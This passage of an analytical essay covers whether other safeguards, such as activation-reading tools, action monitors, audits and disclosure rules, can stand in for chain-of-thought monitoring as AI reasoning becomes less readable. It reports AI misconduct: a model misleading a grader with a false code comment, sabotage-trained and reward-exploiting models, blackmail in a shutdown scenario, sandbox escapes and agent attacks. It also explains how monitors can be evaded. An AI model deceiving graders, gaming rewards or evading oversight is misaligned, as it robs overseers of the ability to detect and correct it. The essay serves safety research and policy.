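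The causes that developers can most easily reverse may not be the ones behind the biggest measured declines. No published experiment shows how much of Astra's loss of monitorability comes from better training, greater depth or pressure on its reasoning. If ability accounts for most of the loss, careful training will slow the decline but not stop it.

Taylor recommends that developers keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence, such as the CoT, out of training so that they serve as independent checks. He also wants them to forecast whether the properties behind their safety arguments will last, so that those arguments "do not silently expire". An argument that relied on GPT-5.5's 1.7% score for control over its reasoning would no longer have held for Astra.

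A decline in readability can also make the text look less worth protecting even as the overall risk rises. In the invented example from the first section, overseers missed 20% of dangerous attempts with readable reasoning and 60% without it. Suppose those rates rise to 40% and 70% as models improve. Giving up the text would then add 0.3 percentage points of risk instead of 0.4, but the risk with the text still in place would have doubled from 0.2% to 0.4%.

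## Whether other safeguards could take its place

In the invented example from the first section, overseers who can't read a model's reasoning miss 60% of its dangerous attempts. Whether the loss is manageable depends mostly on how far other safeguards could reduce that figure. A full replacement for chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring would have to use little enough compute to run on everything a model does, and warn people before the model acts. It would also have to work on a model that reasons in activations, since developers would need it most then.

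UK AISI concluded in May 2026 that emerging methods "are not yet mature enough to compensate" for the erosion of readable reasoning it expects. Anthropic has since published two of the most promising methods, which both turn a model's activations into words.

### Describing activations in words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to get a written account of what a model represents at a single point in a text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works in four steps:

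1. Researchers copy the activation at one token, a long list of numbers, from one layer of the model.
2. A second language model, the verbaliser, receives the list in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A third model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original list of numbers.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to close copies, and adjusts the reconstructor to make its copies closer.

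The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. Untrained copies write nonsense about activations, so the team first trained them on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text.

The score for a reconstruction is

score = 1 − (average squared error of the copies ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and a score of 1 is a perfect copy. Training on summaries alone gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

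### Why a good reconstruction doesn't prove the description

This training doesn't check whether a description is true. Suppose a text discusses a Korean dynasty, and the description names a king of that dynasty whom the text never mentions. The reconstructor may only need to identify the dynasty, and the name of any of its kings is enough for that. In that case, the false claim improves the copy about as much as a true one would.

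Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and that this rate stayed roughly flat while the reconstructions improved. They could check those claims against the text, but nobody can check claims about what the model is planning that way. They suggest trusting general themes more than details, and giving more weight to claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens, since both kinds were true more often. Deleting a true claim from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

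The verbaliser and reconstructor could also develop a private code. In some early runs that skipped the training on summaries, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score kept rising. The finished NLAs seem to have avoided this. When the team paraphrased their descriptions, shuffled the bullet points or translated them into French, the score fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. The team still thinks enough further training would probably produce a private code.

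Omissions are the most serious safety problem with these descriptions. An invented detail wastes an investigator's time, but if a description omits a plan, the investigator misses the attempt. The score does little to reveal omissions because it weights all variation in the activations equally. If a plan to deceive the overseers accounted for 5% of that variation, and grammar, subject and format for the rest, a description that never mentioned the plan could still score 0.95.

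### What the descriptions have found

Auditors have nevertheless learned things from NLAs that they could not have learned from the model's own text. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA descriptions showed that it had been treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. This led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

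In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro, a kind of programming shortcut, after being told not to. It also added a line to its code stating that it had used no macros. According to the NLA's output, the model was thinking about a grader and treated the line as a way to mislead it. The model wrote none of this thinking down, so a CoT monitor would have had only the code to examine.

The team also used NLAs to look for models that recognise a test without mentioning it. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned the suspicion. The NLA also flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

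The hardest trial was an auditing game using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score AI answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. AI auditors with an NLA could find the underlying cause without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. But the team read the activations at a layer where previous work had located the relevant concept. An NLA trained on a later layer revealed individual quirks but not the scoring systems behind them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose.

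In one evaluation, Opus 4.6's written text revealed its suspicion of being tested more often than the NLA did. The team had sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, and the NLA showed no sign of the suspicion even on tokens right next to where the model stated it.

Sampling is hard to avoid because NLAs take a lot of compute. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript at a single layer would produce about 5 million tokens of text, while a CoT monitor reads the 10,000 tokens once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical, but an agent doing serious work can easily produce one. They also had to train an NLA for each model they studied, which took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors for a 27-billion-parameter open model. For now, NLAs suit investigators who already have a suspicious passage to examine.

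### A cheaper reading, one word at a time

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) and the technical paper it summarises, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a method that costs far less. Researchers calculate how a tiny change in an activation would affect what the model produces at that point and later. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts, which gives one table of numbers, J, for each layer. To read an activation, they compute

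word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × activation))

Here W is the table that the model uses to turn its final activations into words, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns them into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to output at some point. The researchers call the tool the Jacobian lens and use "J-space" for the part of the activations that it picks out.

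When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers "8" without writing "spider", but the lens shows "spider" partway through the calculation. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, Claude answered "6", so the pattern helped produce the answer. When they removed the strongest J-space patterns throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled facts but could do almost no multi-step reasoning.

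That result is encouraging for oversight, because an elaborate plan requires multi-step reasoning, which ought to pass through the part of the model that the lens can read. The technical paper doesn't claim that it always will. Skills that a model has practised enough to perform automatically seem to bypass the J-space, and well-practised misbehaviour could too.

The lens can also give very early warning. Anthropic applied it to a model whose training had led it to sabotage code. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed the words "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" as the model began its reply, though the output looked unremarkable. The words didn't appear when a normal model was given the same requests.

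But a list of words has no grammar to show who is deceiving whom, which a sentence in a CoT usually makes clear. "Fake" and "fraud" ranked highly both when Opus 4.6 passed off another AI's approval as a human's and when Opus 4.5 correctly recognised some search results as fabricated. Sonnet 4.5 produced "fake" when it noticed that a scenario was staged. A monitor that raised an alarm at "fake" would therefore flag a model that was lying, a model that was being lied to, and a model that was being tested.

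The lens also has trouble with concepts that have no single-token name, and some of its lists make no sense to people. But outsiders can easily check it, since Anthropic has released the code. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face's website, reproduces a small example on an open model.

Developers could use the two tools together. If the lens flagged 20 suspicious tokens in a 10,000-token transcript, an NLA could describe them in about 10,000 tokens, about as long as the transcript itself. But the NLA would never examine a passage that the lens had not flagged.

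### Models that don't reason only in text

These results come from models that write their reasoning in ordinary language. The largest test on a model that does some of its reasoning in another form is Engels and colleagues' study of Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma.

DiffusionGemma starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block, usually 12 to 16 times and at most 48. For each position, it passes its current guess to the next revision, along with a list of numbers that blends the candidate tokens. If the model gives "cat" a 60% chance and "dog" 30%, the list is mostly the numbers for "cat" mixed with some of those for "dog".

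If nobody can read the blends, the longest unread computation is up to 28.6 times as long as in the ordinary Gemma model with the same base. To see how much the blends mattered, the team removed the distinctions among all candidates with less than a 3% chance. Performance on maths, science and coding tests stayed the same. More than 85% of the remaining candidates were words that ended up at or near the same position, or close relatives of those words. If those candidates count as readable, the unread computation is only 1.1 times as long as in the ordinary model.

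This is better evidence than an NLA's high reconstruction score, which shows that a description contains much of what was in an activation. Engels and colleagues showed that, at least on those tests, the model could do without nearly everything they couldn't read. A developer could run the model permanently with this restriction, so that the discarded numbers could never carry a plan. But the surviving candidates keep their exact probabilities, which leaves some room for a code.

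The same approach would be awkward with an NLA. A developer could in principle force each step of a latent-reasoning model through a written description and let the model continue only from the rebuilt activation. But that would take about 500 tokens per step, and having the model reason in text would take less computation.

DiffusionGemma can still use steps that its final text doesn't show. The team asked it to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In some runs, it first wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor could see the 3 if the intermediate guesses were saved, but checking them all would mean reading far more text.

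In tests, DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma, but its answers ran over many blocks, and each finished block became ordinary text before the next began. Nobody knows how well monitoring would work if a later model could fit a whole plan into one large block.

Engels and colleagues cite several studies of CODI, a small research model that reasons in activations. The researchers in those studies read its intermediate steps with the logit lens, a simpler forerunner of the Jacobian lens, and altered the steps to change its behaviour in the expected way. But CODI often doesn't need these steps, as an earlier section described, so they may be unusually easy to read. The team still lists applying NLAs to DiffusionGemma as an open problem.

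None of this work concerns a looped model like the one OpenAI has reportedly built. The tools might still carry over. Repeated layers have to take their own output as input, so the activations probably keep a similar format from one loop to the next, and a lens fitted to one loop might work on another. Testing this would require access to a large looped model.

### Reasoning written in code

A model could also keep writing out its reasoning, but in text that people can't follow. Schulz calls this encoded reasoning and distinguishes three forms: language that drifts from ordinary usage, messages deliberately hidden in innocent-looking text, and "alien reasoning", which presumably uses concepts that people lack. In each case, a separate AI system might be able to translate the text into ordinary language.

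A developer might detect the second form by adapting the check for private codes in NLAs. Another model would paraphrase the CoT, and the original model would continue from the paraphrase. If the original model did much worse, its exact wording must have carried something that the paraphrasing model didn't understand. Activations might then help decode it. A model that writes 27 in cipher probably still has to represent 27 to calculate with it, and a lens might show the plain number.

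A translator that works on a simple cipher might fail on a code that a model developed gradually during training. Researchers also couldn't check the translation of such a code against the original text, which they have only when they set the cipher themselves.

### Watching actions

Monitoring actions doesn't depend on how a model reasons, because the monitor reads the commands an agent issues and their results. UK AISI describes control protocols that go further by blocking suspicious outputs, undoing their effects, or discarding them and having the model try again.

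In AISI's sandbox experiment, described in the previous section, the monitor had no access to the model's reasoning, so the results give some idea of how well overseers could monitor a model whose reasoning they couldn't read. The monitor often missed escapes from the most weakly defended sandbox but caught nearly all those that needed the most complicated steps. Better containment therefore seems to stop some attempts and make the rest easier to detect, because they take more steps that a monitor can see.

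The main disadvantage of an action monitor is that it detects problems later. An agent may write early in a task that it will delete the backups once it has changed the records. A CoT monitor can flag the plan then, while an action monitor may detect nothing unusual until the agent issues the delete command. To stop that command, the developer has to hold each command until the monitor has checked it. If an agent issues 200 commands and each check takes three seconds, the task takes ten minutes longer. Many customers would accept that delay on a day-long task but not on a five-minute one.

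Even a perfect check of every command would miss some harms. An agent that slants research or hides a flaw in code issues the same kinds of commands as an honest one, so someone has to check the work itself.

Limits on access work regardless of how an agent reasons. But they block only actions that someone thought to rule out, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack had supposedly been isolated from one another.

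### Auditing a model that may recognise the test

Audits give the earliest protection because they can stop a release. They also depend most on auditors knowing how a model interprets its situation, as an Anthropic test shows. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs.

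If the model had taken the situation to be real, 180 clean runs would suggest a true rate of no more than about 1.7%. But in 71% of the runs Sonnet wrote that the scenario was a test. The researchers then used the Jacobian lens to find the patterns for words such as "fictional" and "scenario" and suppressed them. Sonnet now mentioned a test in only 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180, or 7%. (Suppressing the patterns may have changed the model in other ways too, and it still refused in the great majority of runs.)

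In this case, auditors learned from the CoT that they couldn't trust the clean result, and they used the lens to get a better one. Without a readable CoT, they would have had to notice the problem from the activations too. The NLA results suggest that they sometimes could. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their measure is good only for comparing one test with another. An NLA flagging 20% of transcripts doesn't mean the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time.

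### How the substitutes compare

| Safeguard | Cost | Coverage | Warning before the act | Effect of training pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoT monitoring | Low | Whatever the model writes down | Often, sometimes many steps ahead | Text can become misleading, even if training grades only answers |
| NLAs | Very high | Selected tokens, usually at one layer | Possible | May drift into a private code |
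| Jacobian lens | Low | Every token, mostly single-word concepts | Possible, but hard to interpret | Ordinary training on text can change the words |
| Action monitoring | Low, plus delay if commands wait for approval | All recorded actions | Only if commands wait for approval | Model may learn less conspicuous methods |
| Audits before release | Moderate, for each model | The situations tested | Yes, for tendencies that show up in tests | Model may learn to behave well only in tests |
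| Limits on access | Lost usefulness | Acts the limits rule out | None, but can prevent the act | Little, unless the model learns to break them |

The last column matters because a safeguard that fails for the same reason as the CoT could not replace it. Activations have had an advantage so far because developers haven't usually trained models to make their activations look good. If developers began to penalise models whenever a lens showed "fraud", they would probably repeat OpenAI's experience with penalising bad thoughts in the CoT.

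The J-space can change even without such penalties. Anthropic's researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a thoughtful reflection on its principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked for one. They then tested it without interruptions. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a test in which an agent had fabricated a software bug, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in its J-space. Suppressing those words raised the score to 0.22.

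So the new words reflected a real improvement in behaviour. But the experiment also shows that teaching a model what to say about itself can change what a lens detects inside it. Developers teach models how to talk about themselves all the time, and we don't know whether behaviour always improves along with the words. In the model whose training led it to sabotage code, later safety training weakened the warning signs in the J-space, but some of the misbehaviour remained.

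### Making the argument that a model is safe

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Schulz, following earlier work by Clymer and colleagues, lists four kinds:

- **Inability:** the system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any plausible use.
- **Control:** it might be able to, but safeguards would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could, but there is good evidence that it won't choose to.
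- **Deference:** another AI system, which people have reason to trust, judges it to be safe.

The two-part argument in the first section is a control case. It claims that the model needs written reasoning for the dangerous act and that a monitor will notice that reasoning. Suppose tests indicate that a model could plan 2% of possible escapes without written reasoning, and that the monitor misses 10% of the others. If the monitor misses every escape planned without written reasoning, about 12% get past it (2% + 98% × 10%). If a later model could plan half of possible escapes without written reasoning, 55% would get past the same monitor. The monitor would still catch 90% of the escapes planned in writing, but the argument would fail because the model would no longer need written reasoning for the other half.

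That first claim is hard to test. A model told not to use its reasoning section may reason in its answer instead, which makes its ability to work without written reasoning look greater than it is. Testers may underestimate that ability if they cut off all extra text, because this also removes filler tokens that could help the model think, or if the model fails on purpose.

For the second claim, Schulz recommends a method that Emmons and colleagues used, in which testers give a model increasing help to evade the monitor. The testers explain how the monitor works, suggest ways to hide, provide private space for planning and search automatically for better instructions. If any instruction lets the model evade the monitor, Schulz thinks the control case fails, because a model in wide use may come across the same advice in published papers. Reinforcement learning against the monitor defeated it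 completely. A developer therefore also has to argue that ordinary training put much less pressure on the model to evade the monitor than this reinforcement learning did, and nobody yet has a rigorous way to compare them.

Without readable reasoning, a developer could still argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe however it reasons. That is difficult to argue for the strongest models' hacking skills after the Hugging Face attack. A control case could instead rest on monitoring a model's actions and limiting its access. Developers can test these safeguards by having a model try its hardest to beat them, and the results don't depend on understanding how it reasons. This seems the most promising way to guard against escapes and cyberattacks, where the dangerous acts are visible. It offers much less protection against sabotage that looks like ordinary work.

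A trustworthiness case would have to cover that kind of sabotage. It would rely on audits, using lenses and NLAs to check whether the model had recognised the tests. Deferring to a trusted AI would require a safety case for that AI too, and if it also reasoned silently, its developers would face the same difficulty.

Schulz also counts a model that reasons in activations as suitable for CoT monitoring if something can translate its reasoning into readable language. The safety case then needs a third claim, that the translation leaves out nothing dangerous. NLAs can't support that claim yet, because an NLA can score well and still omit something serious. The DiffusionGemma experiment comes closer, since a developer can remove the unreadable part of the reasoning and see whether the model still works. If a model were built from the start to pass that test, people might be able to oversee it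 even if it reasoned partly in numbers. But DiffusionGemma passed largely because its design ties the numbers closely to words, and a company that wanted the full benefit of latent reasoning would have a reason to loosen that tie.

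## Whether developers can be kept from giving it up

Tools for reading activations may one day make up for the loss of readable text, but competition could leave researchers too little time to develop them. If one company can sell a cheaper or more capable model by letting it reason in activations, its rivals will be tempted to do the same before anyone can monitor such models properly. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*, compares this to an arms race, in which each country builds weapons for its own safety and so frightens the others into building more. She thinks OpenAI started such a race when it released Astra in September 2026.

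### What a company gains and loses

Written reasoning is expensive because every token requires a forward pass. A looped model can save money by writing fewer tokens, but each of its passes takes more computing. Suppose an ordinary model solves a problem in 2,000 tokens. A version that runs half of its layers twice does 1.5 times as much computing per token, so it is cheaper only if it needs fewer than about 1,330 tokens. At 1,200 tokens, it uses 10% less computing than the ordinary model.

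Companies face a similar choice even with ordinary designs. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI found a fairly small model with long written reasoning can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more computing, and a company that answers millions of requests pays for the extra computing on each one. OpenAI's researchers listed the wish to save computing as one reason its models from GPT-5 to Astra had become less transparent.

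*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, written in 2025 at the research group Aether, gives six reasons to expect developers to switch to reasoning in activations and seven to doubt that they will. Several of these arguments look different after Astra.

The main technical objection was that such models are slow to train, because training can't process a token until it has the activations from the previous one. This is still true of designs that carry activations from one token to the next, but a looped model repeats its layers within a single token, so training can still process all the tokens of a text at once. That may be why looping seems to have reached a leading model first. The objection also matters less as companies shift computing towards reinforcement learning, where the reward usually comes once per attempt instead of once per token.

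Another objection has held up better. A deeper model takes longer to process each batch of training data, and companies rarely let a training run last more than six months, so a model twice as deep may get through only about half as many batches. Developers can make the batches bigger, but beyond a certain size this helps very little. Loops add depth as extra layers do, so this slowdown may help explain why most recent published models use so few loops.

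The article also argued that natural language is hard to abandon. Developers have an enormous supply of human writing that spells out reasoning, but no comparable supply of reasoning in activations. Models also have to produce emails and computer code, so a model that reasoned in activations would have to translate its private concepts back into language. Astra fits this argument, since it still writes out much of its reasoning.

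Readable reasoning also has commercial value. Developers use it to learn why a model ignored an instruction, and some of their safety training and misuse filters rely on text. One commenter on the article pointed out that a model can reread its written reasoning, mark where it went wrong and learn from the corrected version, which would be hard to do with activations. Customer trust is a limited incentive to keep reasoning readable, because customers may never see the full text. Anthropic shows outside users only a summary, and developers in general worry that competitors could train models on the raw reasoning.

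According to the article, companies probably wouldn't keep readable reasoning for long if the alternative proved much more capable. Astra partly supports that view. OpenAI released the model despite reporting "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", but it also reportedly limited its use of looping to keep the text readable.

### Would proof that rivals are holding back be enough?

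This race could arise in two ways. Each company might prefer to keep its models readable as long as its rivals do the same, and give up readability only because it fears being left behind. Proof that its rivals are keeping their models readable would then be enough to stop the race. Alternatively, each company might switch even if it had that proof, because it could then take its rivals' customers. In that case proof wouldn't stop the race and might even encourage a company to switch, so only a penalty or a binding agreement would help.

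Jacob Davies and Theo Bearman lean towards optimism. In the November 2026 version of *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, they write that most leading developers seem to value monitorability but may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without assurance that competitors will too. They also concede that Astra's release suggests bad publicity alone may not be enough to deter developers from giving it up.

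Olson is closer to the gloomier reading. She writes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have decided that the commercial edge is worth pursuing as the company heads for a stock market listing. Outsiders can't tell which reading is right, because a company would behave the same way whether it feared its rivals or wanted their customers. A verified agreement would help to show which, since a company that only wanted assurance about its rivals would have no reason to refuse.

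### What the three developers have said

The fullest statement of shared norms is a brief published on 27 January 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It recommends that developers publish monitorability tests, avoid training the chain of thought (CoT) to "look nice", and prefer architectures that need written reasoning. But the last two recommendations apply only if "all else" is equal. If an unreadable design is cheaper, all else isn't equal, so a company could adopt it without breaking the norm. Korbak and colleagues, in a paper that staff from all three companies signed, ask developers only to consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

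OpenAI went further in one respect at Astra's launch in September, when Pachocki promised to withhold scaling if monitoring became too weak, though he named no threshold. Since GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, OpenAI has also published comparisons of monitors with and without access to the CoT, which let outsiders see some of the decline. Astra's documentation says that the set of tasks the model can do without CoT "is greatly expanded".

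Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, from October 2026, calls monitoring the model "more challenging compared to past models". It also describes the model's chain of thought as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". The company says it may give outsiders raw reasoning text if doing so is proportionate to a specific assurance purpose.

Anthropic said on 15 October that it would "generally seek" to share information about a model's architecture with external evaluators if it was "highly relevant" to assessing risk. It added that such information could easily leak. Its September documentation for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports slightly more control over the chain of thought than in Mythos Preview.

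The Google DeepMind and Anthropic statements, which Davies and Bearman collect, cover what the companies will measure and whom they may tell, and neither rules out any design. Of the three, only Pachocki's promise describes stopping anything, and OpenAI would decide for itself when the promise applied.

### Where to draw the line

A firmer commitment would have to specify what it forbids. It could ban any design that feeds unreadable results back through the same layers, or allow such designs up to a set limit on opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation without a readable step.

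The table applies both rules to imaginary models. It assumes 90 unread steps per layer, as in the earlier example, and an invented threshold of 20,000 steps.

| Design | Unread steps | Categorical rule | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 ordinary layers | 9,000 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 50 layers run twice per token | 9,000 | Barred | Allowed |
| 50 layers run six times per token | 27,000 | Barred | Barred |
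| 300 ordinary layers | 27,000 | Allowed | Barred |
| 100 layers with activations carried through 10,000 passes | 90,000,000 | Barred | Barred |

The threshold seems fairer for the 50-layer model run twice. That model can do no more unread steps in a row than the ordinary 100-layer model, so it is hard to see why only one of them should be legal. Redwood Research adds that a company can work out depth before it starts training, which makes a depth limit easier to apply than a limit on monitorability itself.

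Supporters of a categorical rule argue that the looped model is closer to the dangerous version than an unlooped model of the same depth, because a company can raise two loops to six much more cheaply than it can build a 300-layer model. They also argue that people find it easier to defend a line they can all recognise. The economist Thomas Schelling made this argument about nuclear weapons. The smallest nuclear bombs are less powerful than the largest conventional ones, but "no nuclear weapons" is a clear place to stop, whereas people could always argue for a slightly higher limit on explosive power.

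The industry also hasn't agreed on a number for the threshold, so no company can yet break it. Even with an agreed number, outsiders couldn't check compliance on their own, because companies keep the layer counts of their best models secret.

But a categorical rule also has a loophole. A developer could store the 50 layers twice and let the copies diverge slightly during training. The result would be an ordinary 100-layer model that did almost exactly what the looped one did. The developer would lose the memory savings but would comply with the rule.

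A categorical rule or a threshold might also ban DiffusionGemma, which researchers found about as easy to monitor as an ordinary model. That depends on whether the blends of candidate words it passes between revisions count as readable.

Combining them might avoid the worst faults of each. A ban could cover designs that carry activations from token to token without limit, since their depth grows for as long as they run. One participant in the discussion under *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* thinks this is feasible because such designs have a precise mathematical definition. A depth limit could cover everything else, including looped models, and count the largest number of loops a model can usefully run rather than the number the company uses. The 50-layer model would then pass if it stopped working beyond two loops and fail if it also worked with six.

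### Testing models instead of designs

The post that opens that discussion proposes judging models by whether overseers can catch their sabotage, regardless of architecture. It argues that companies' reports on the risks of their models now depend heavily on the claim that the models can't carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor or an audit catching them. It therefore proposes that companies agree not to use a model, even internally, unless tests show that it can't carry out such sabotage undetected when testers have done their best to make it succeed. In these tests, the monitor could use any interpretability tools that the company uses in practice.

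A company that failed could improve its monitoring or undo the change that caused the failure. The proposal's main attraction is that people who disagree about the value of the chain of thought could all accept it. A model that reasons in its activations would pass if good tools turn out to make that reasoning easy to monitor.

The hardest part is deciding how much to help the model get past the monitor. The post suggests training it directly to do so for now, and predicts that current models will fail even then. Later, this would probably be too severe a test, and testers should instead apply about as much pressure to evade monitors as the model's real training might.

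A reply on the same page argues that the test comes too late. By the time a company can run it, staff have spent months on a model they badly want to release. They will dispute whether the testers pushed too hard and whether an improved monitor is good enough. Repeating a large training run is so expensive that the company would probably settle for a little extra training to repair the problem. The test also covers only the kinds of sabotage its designers thought of, whereas the model's readable reasoning can reveal problems nobody was looking for.

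Another comment counters that it is easier to get a design dropped once there is evidence that it does harm. That is plausible, but the evidence could take several generations of models to appear. As an invented example, suppose ordinary models can do 4-minute tasks without writing out their reasoning, and this length doubles with each generation, to 8, 16 and 32 minutes, while a new design triples it, to 12, 36 and 108. After one generation, the difference between 8 and 12 minutes could easily be attributed to better training. After three, the difference between 32 and 108 is unmistakable, but by then the company has built its tools and its next model around the new design.

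The reply therefore favours a commitment on architecture as well as one on monitorability. Having both seems better, because a design rule applies before companies spend money on building the model, and a monitorability test can catch problems the rule missed. The main weakness is that companies would commit to giving up a design before anyone had shown it was dangerous.

### Making companies report

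Any of these rules would require information that companies don't now publish. In its September 2026 proposal, Redwood Research asks them to report the range of opaque serial depths among all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This would include prototypes that no customer will use. Otherwise, a company could release shallow models while developing a deep one, and outsiders would learn of the deep one only when it was nearly finished.

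The proposal also deals with the confusion over units, because a company could state its model's depth as a multiple of a named open model's depth, calculated the same way. Anyone could calculate the open model's depth, whereas outsiders can't check Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4.

Outside verifiers might not need to see the architecture. Redwood suggests they could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. This would protect trade secrets, but it depends on employees being willing to contradict their employer. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, whatever the reason, may discourage them.

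Redwood also proposes that companies publish a policy in which they explain which designs they think could reduce monitorability, what evidence would change their minds, and how they would weigh readability against performance. Companies would disclose roughly how much research computing and how many staff they devote to such designs. This disclosure might be the most useful early warning, since a company that devotes a fifth of its research computing to unreadable reasoning probably intends to use it.

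Davies and Bearman concentrate on measuring the text and the monitor. They describe CoT monitoring as a chain of five conditions and propose something to disclose for each:

| Condition | What developers would disclose |
| --- | --- |
| The CoT exists and the model needs it for complex reasoning | Raw reasoning text and relevant architectural details, for qualified outsiders only |
| People can read it | An average legibility score from 0 to 4, with a model as grader and human ratings as a check |
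| It reflects the real computation | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past it |
| The CoT adds something to watching actions | Results for monitors that see only actions, only the CoT, or both |

The faithfulness tests include the hint and paraphrasing tests described earlier. Another test alters the CoT and checks whether the model does worse, as it should if it needs the text.

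Davies and Bearman chose these measures from 21 candidates, scoring each from 1 to 5 on criteria such as how informative it was and how easily outsiders could verify it. When they compared the companies' disclosures up to mid-October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got full marks for the last item and partial marks for the other four. They conclude that all five are feasible because at least one company has reported on each. That is a little generous, since no company has fully reported on any of the first four. But the disclosures do show that companies already run many of the necessary tests. Several companies also shared internal models and their raw reasoning with METR for a pilot assessment in early 2026, so there is a precedent for giving outsiders access.

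### What law could add

Reporting on monitorability is still voluntary, according to Davies and Bearman. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. A company could therefore report an attack by its agents on time but have no record of their reasoning, because it had deleted the text or the agents had written none.

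This matters for more than technical investigation. In *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Winter (2026) and Cullen O'Keefe argue that AI which people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that companies must not make AI more capable by making it harder to scrutinize. The article starts from the incidents of 2026, including the Hugging Face attack, an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems in May, a Gemini model that broke out of a test and hacked several companies, and Anthropic agents that sent a false tip to a real police department.

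The false tip shows why lawyers might care about readable reasoning. Courts usually treat someone who lies to the police differently from someone who makes an honest mistake, and they look for evidence of what the person knew. When an AI agent gives a false tip, its developer may be held responsible. A court might want to know whether the agent invented the tip or misunderstood its task, and whether earlier reasoning had given the developer any warning. If the reasoning took place in activations, the developer could more easily claim that it couldn't have known. A law that made companies keep reasoning records, or held them responsible for harm that they had made impossible to explain, would weaken the incentive to choose unreadable designs.

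Google DeepMind has been a source of proposals for direct regulation. In an essay for the company's new institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan suggest that developers and regulators could cap opaque serial depth, or require developers to show that less transparent systems are just as easy to monitor. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, proposes a standards body led by the United States. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and passing the body's tests might later become compulsory. Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate*, an Argentine press account, describes both proposals. The institute says that its contributors won't always agree, so its essays are not company policy.

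A 30-day review would be a poor way to control architecture. Developers choose a design many months before release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. A regulator that wanted to preserve readable reasoning would have to intervene before training, which would be much more intrusive.

### Freezing a useful design or rewarding good-looking text

A ban could also discourage companies from developing models that are easier to monitor. Future models might reason in activations that interpretability tools can read more reliably than text, but companies would have little reason to develop such models if they couldn't use them. Directly grading a model's reasoning might likewise make the model better behaved, even though this puts pressure on the chain of thought.

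Shah and Dragan's second option answers part of this objection, because a developer could go ahead with a new design after showing that it was just as easy to monitor. The Frontier Model Forum's preference for written reasoning also applies only until interpretability offers similar insight. A rule for the most capable models would leave researchers free to study other designs at a smaller scale, as they already do. But it would be hard to decide when the evidence for an exemption was good enough, and someone other than the developer would need to judge it, because the developer would have an incentive to approve its own design.

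It is harder to stop companies from raising their scores without improving what the scores are meant to measure. A legibility score rates only how easy the text is to follow, so a model that wrote a clear, innocent-sounding account of a harmful plan would get full marks. Training models to score well would apply the same pressure that teaches them to hide their intentions. For a similar reason, the forum doesn't recommend making internal reasoning public, since developers might then tidy it up for readers.

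Davies and Bearman reply that it is harder to fake several measures at once. A model would look suspicious if its reasoning were very clear but it often got past the monitor. They also avoid naming particular tests, so that companies can't train for them. But this lets each company choose the tests that make it look best, and it makes companies hard to compare, which Davies and Bearman themselves complain about. Hassabis's suggestion of secret tests set by an independent body would deal with both problems better, provided the body had access to the raw text.

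Depth depends on a model's design, so companies can't lower their depth figures by polishing the reasoning text. This makes depth a useful addition to the other measures, though a shallow model may still write misleading reasoning.

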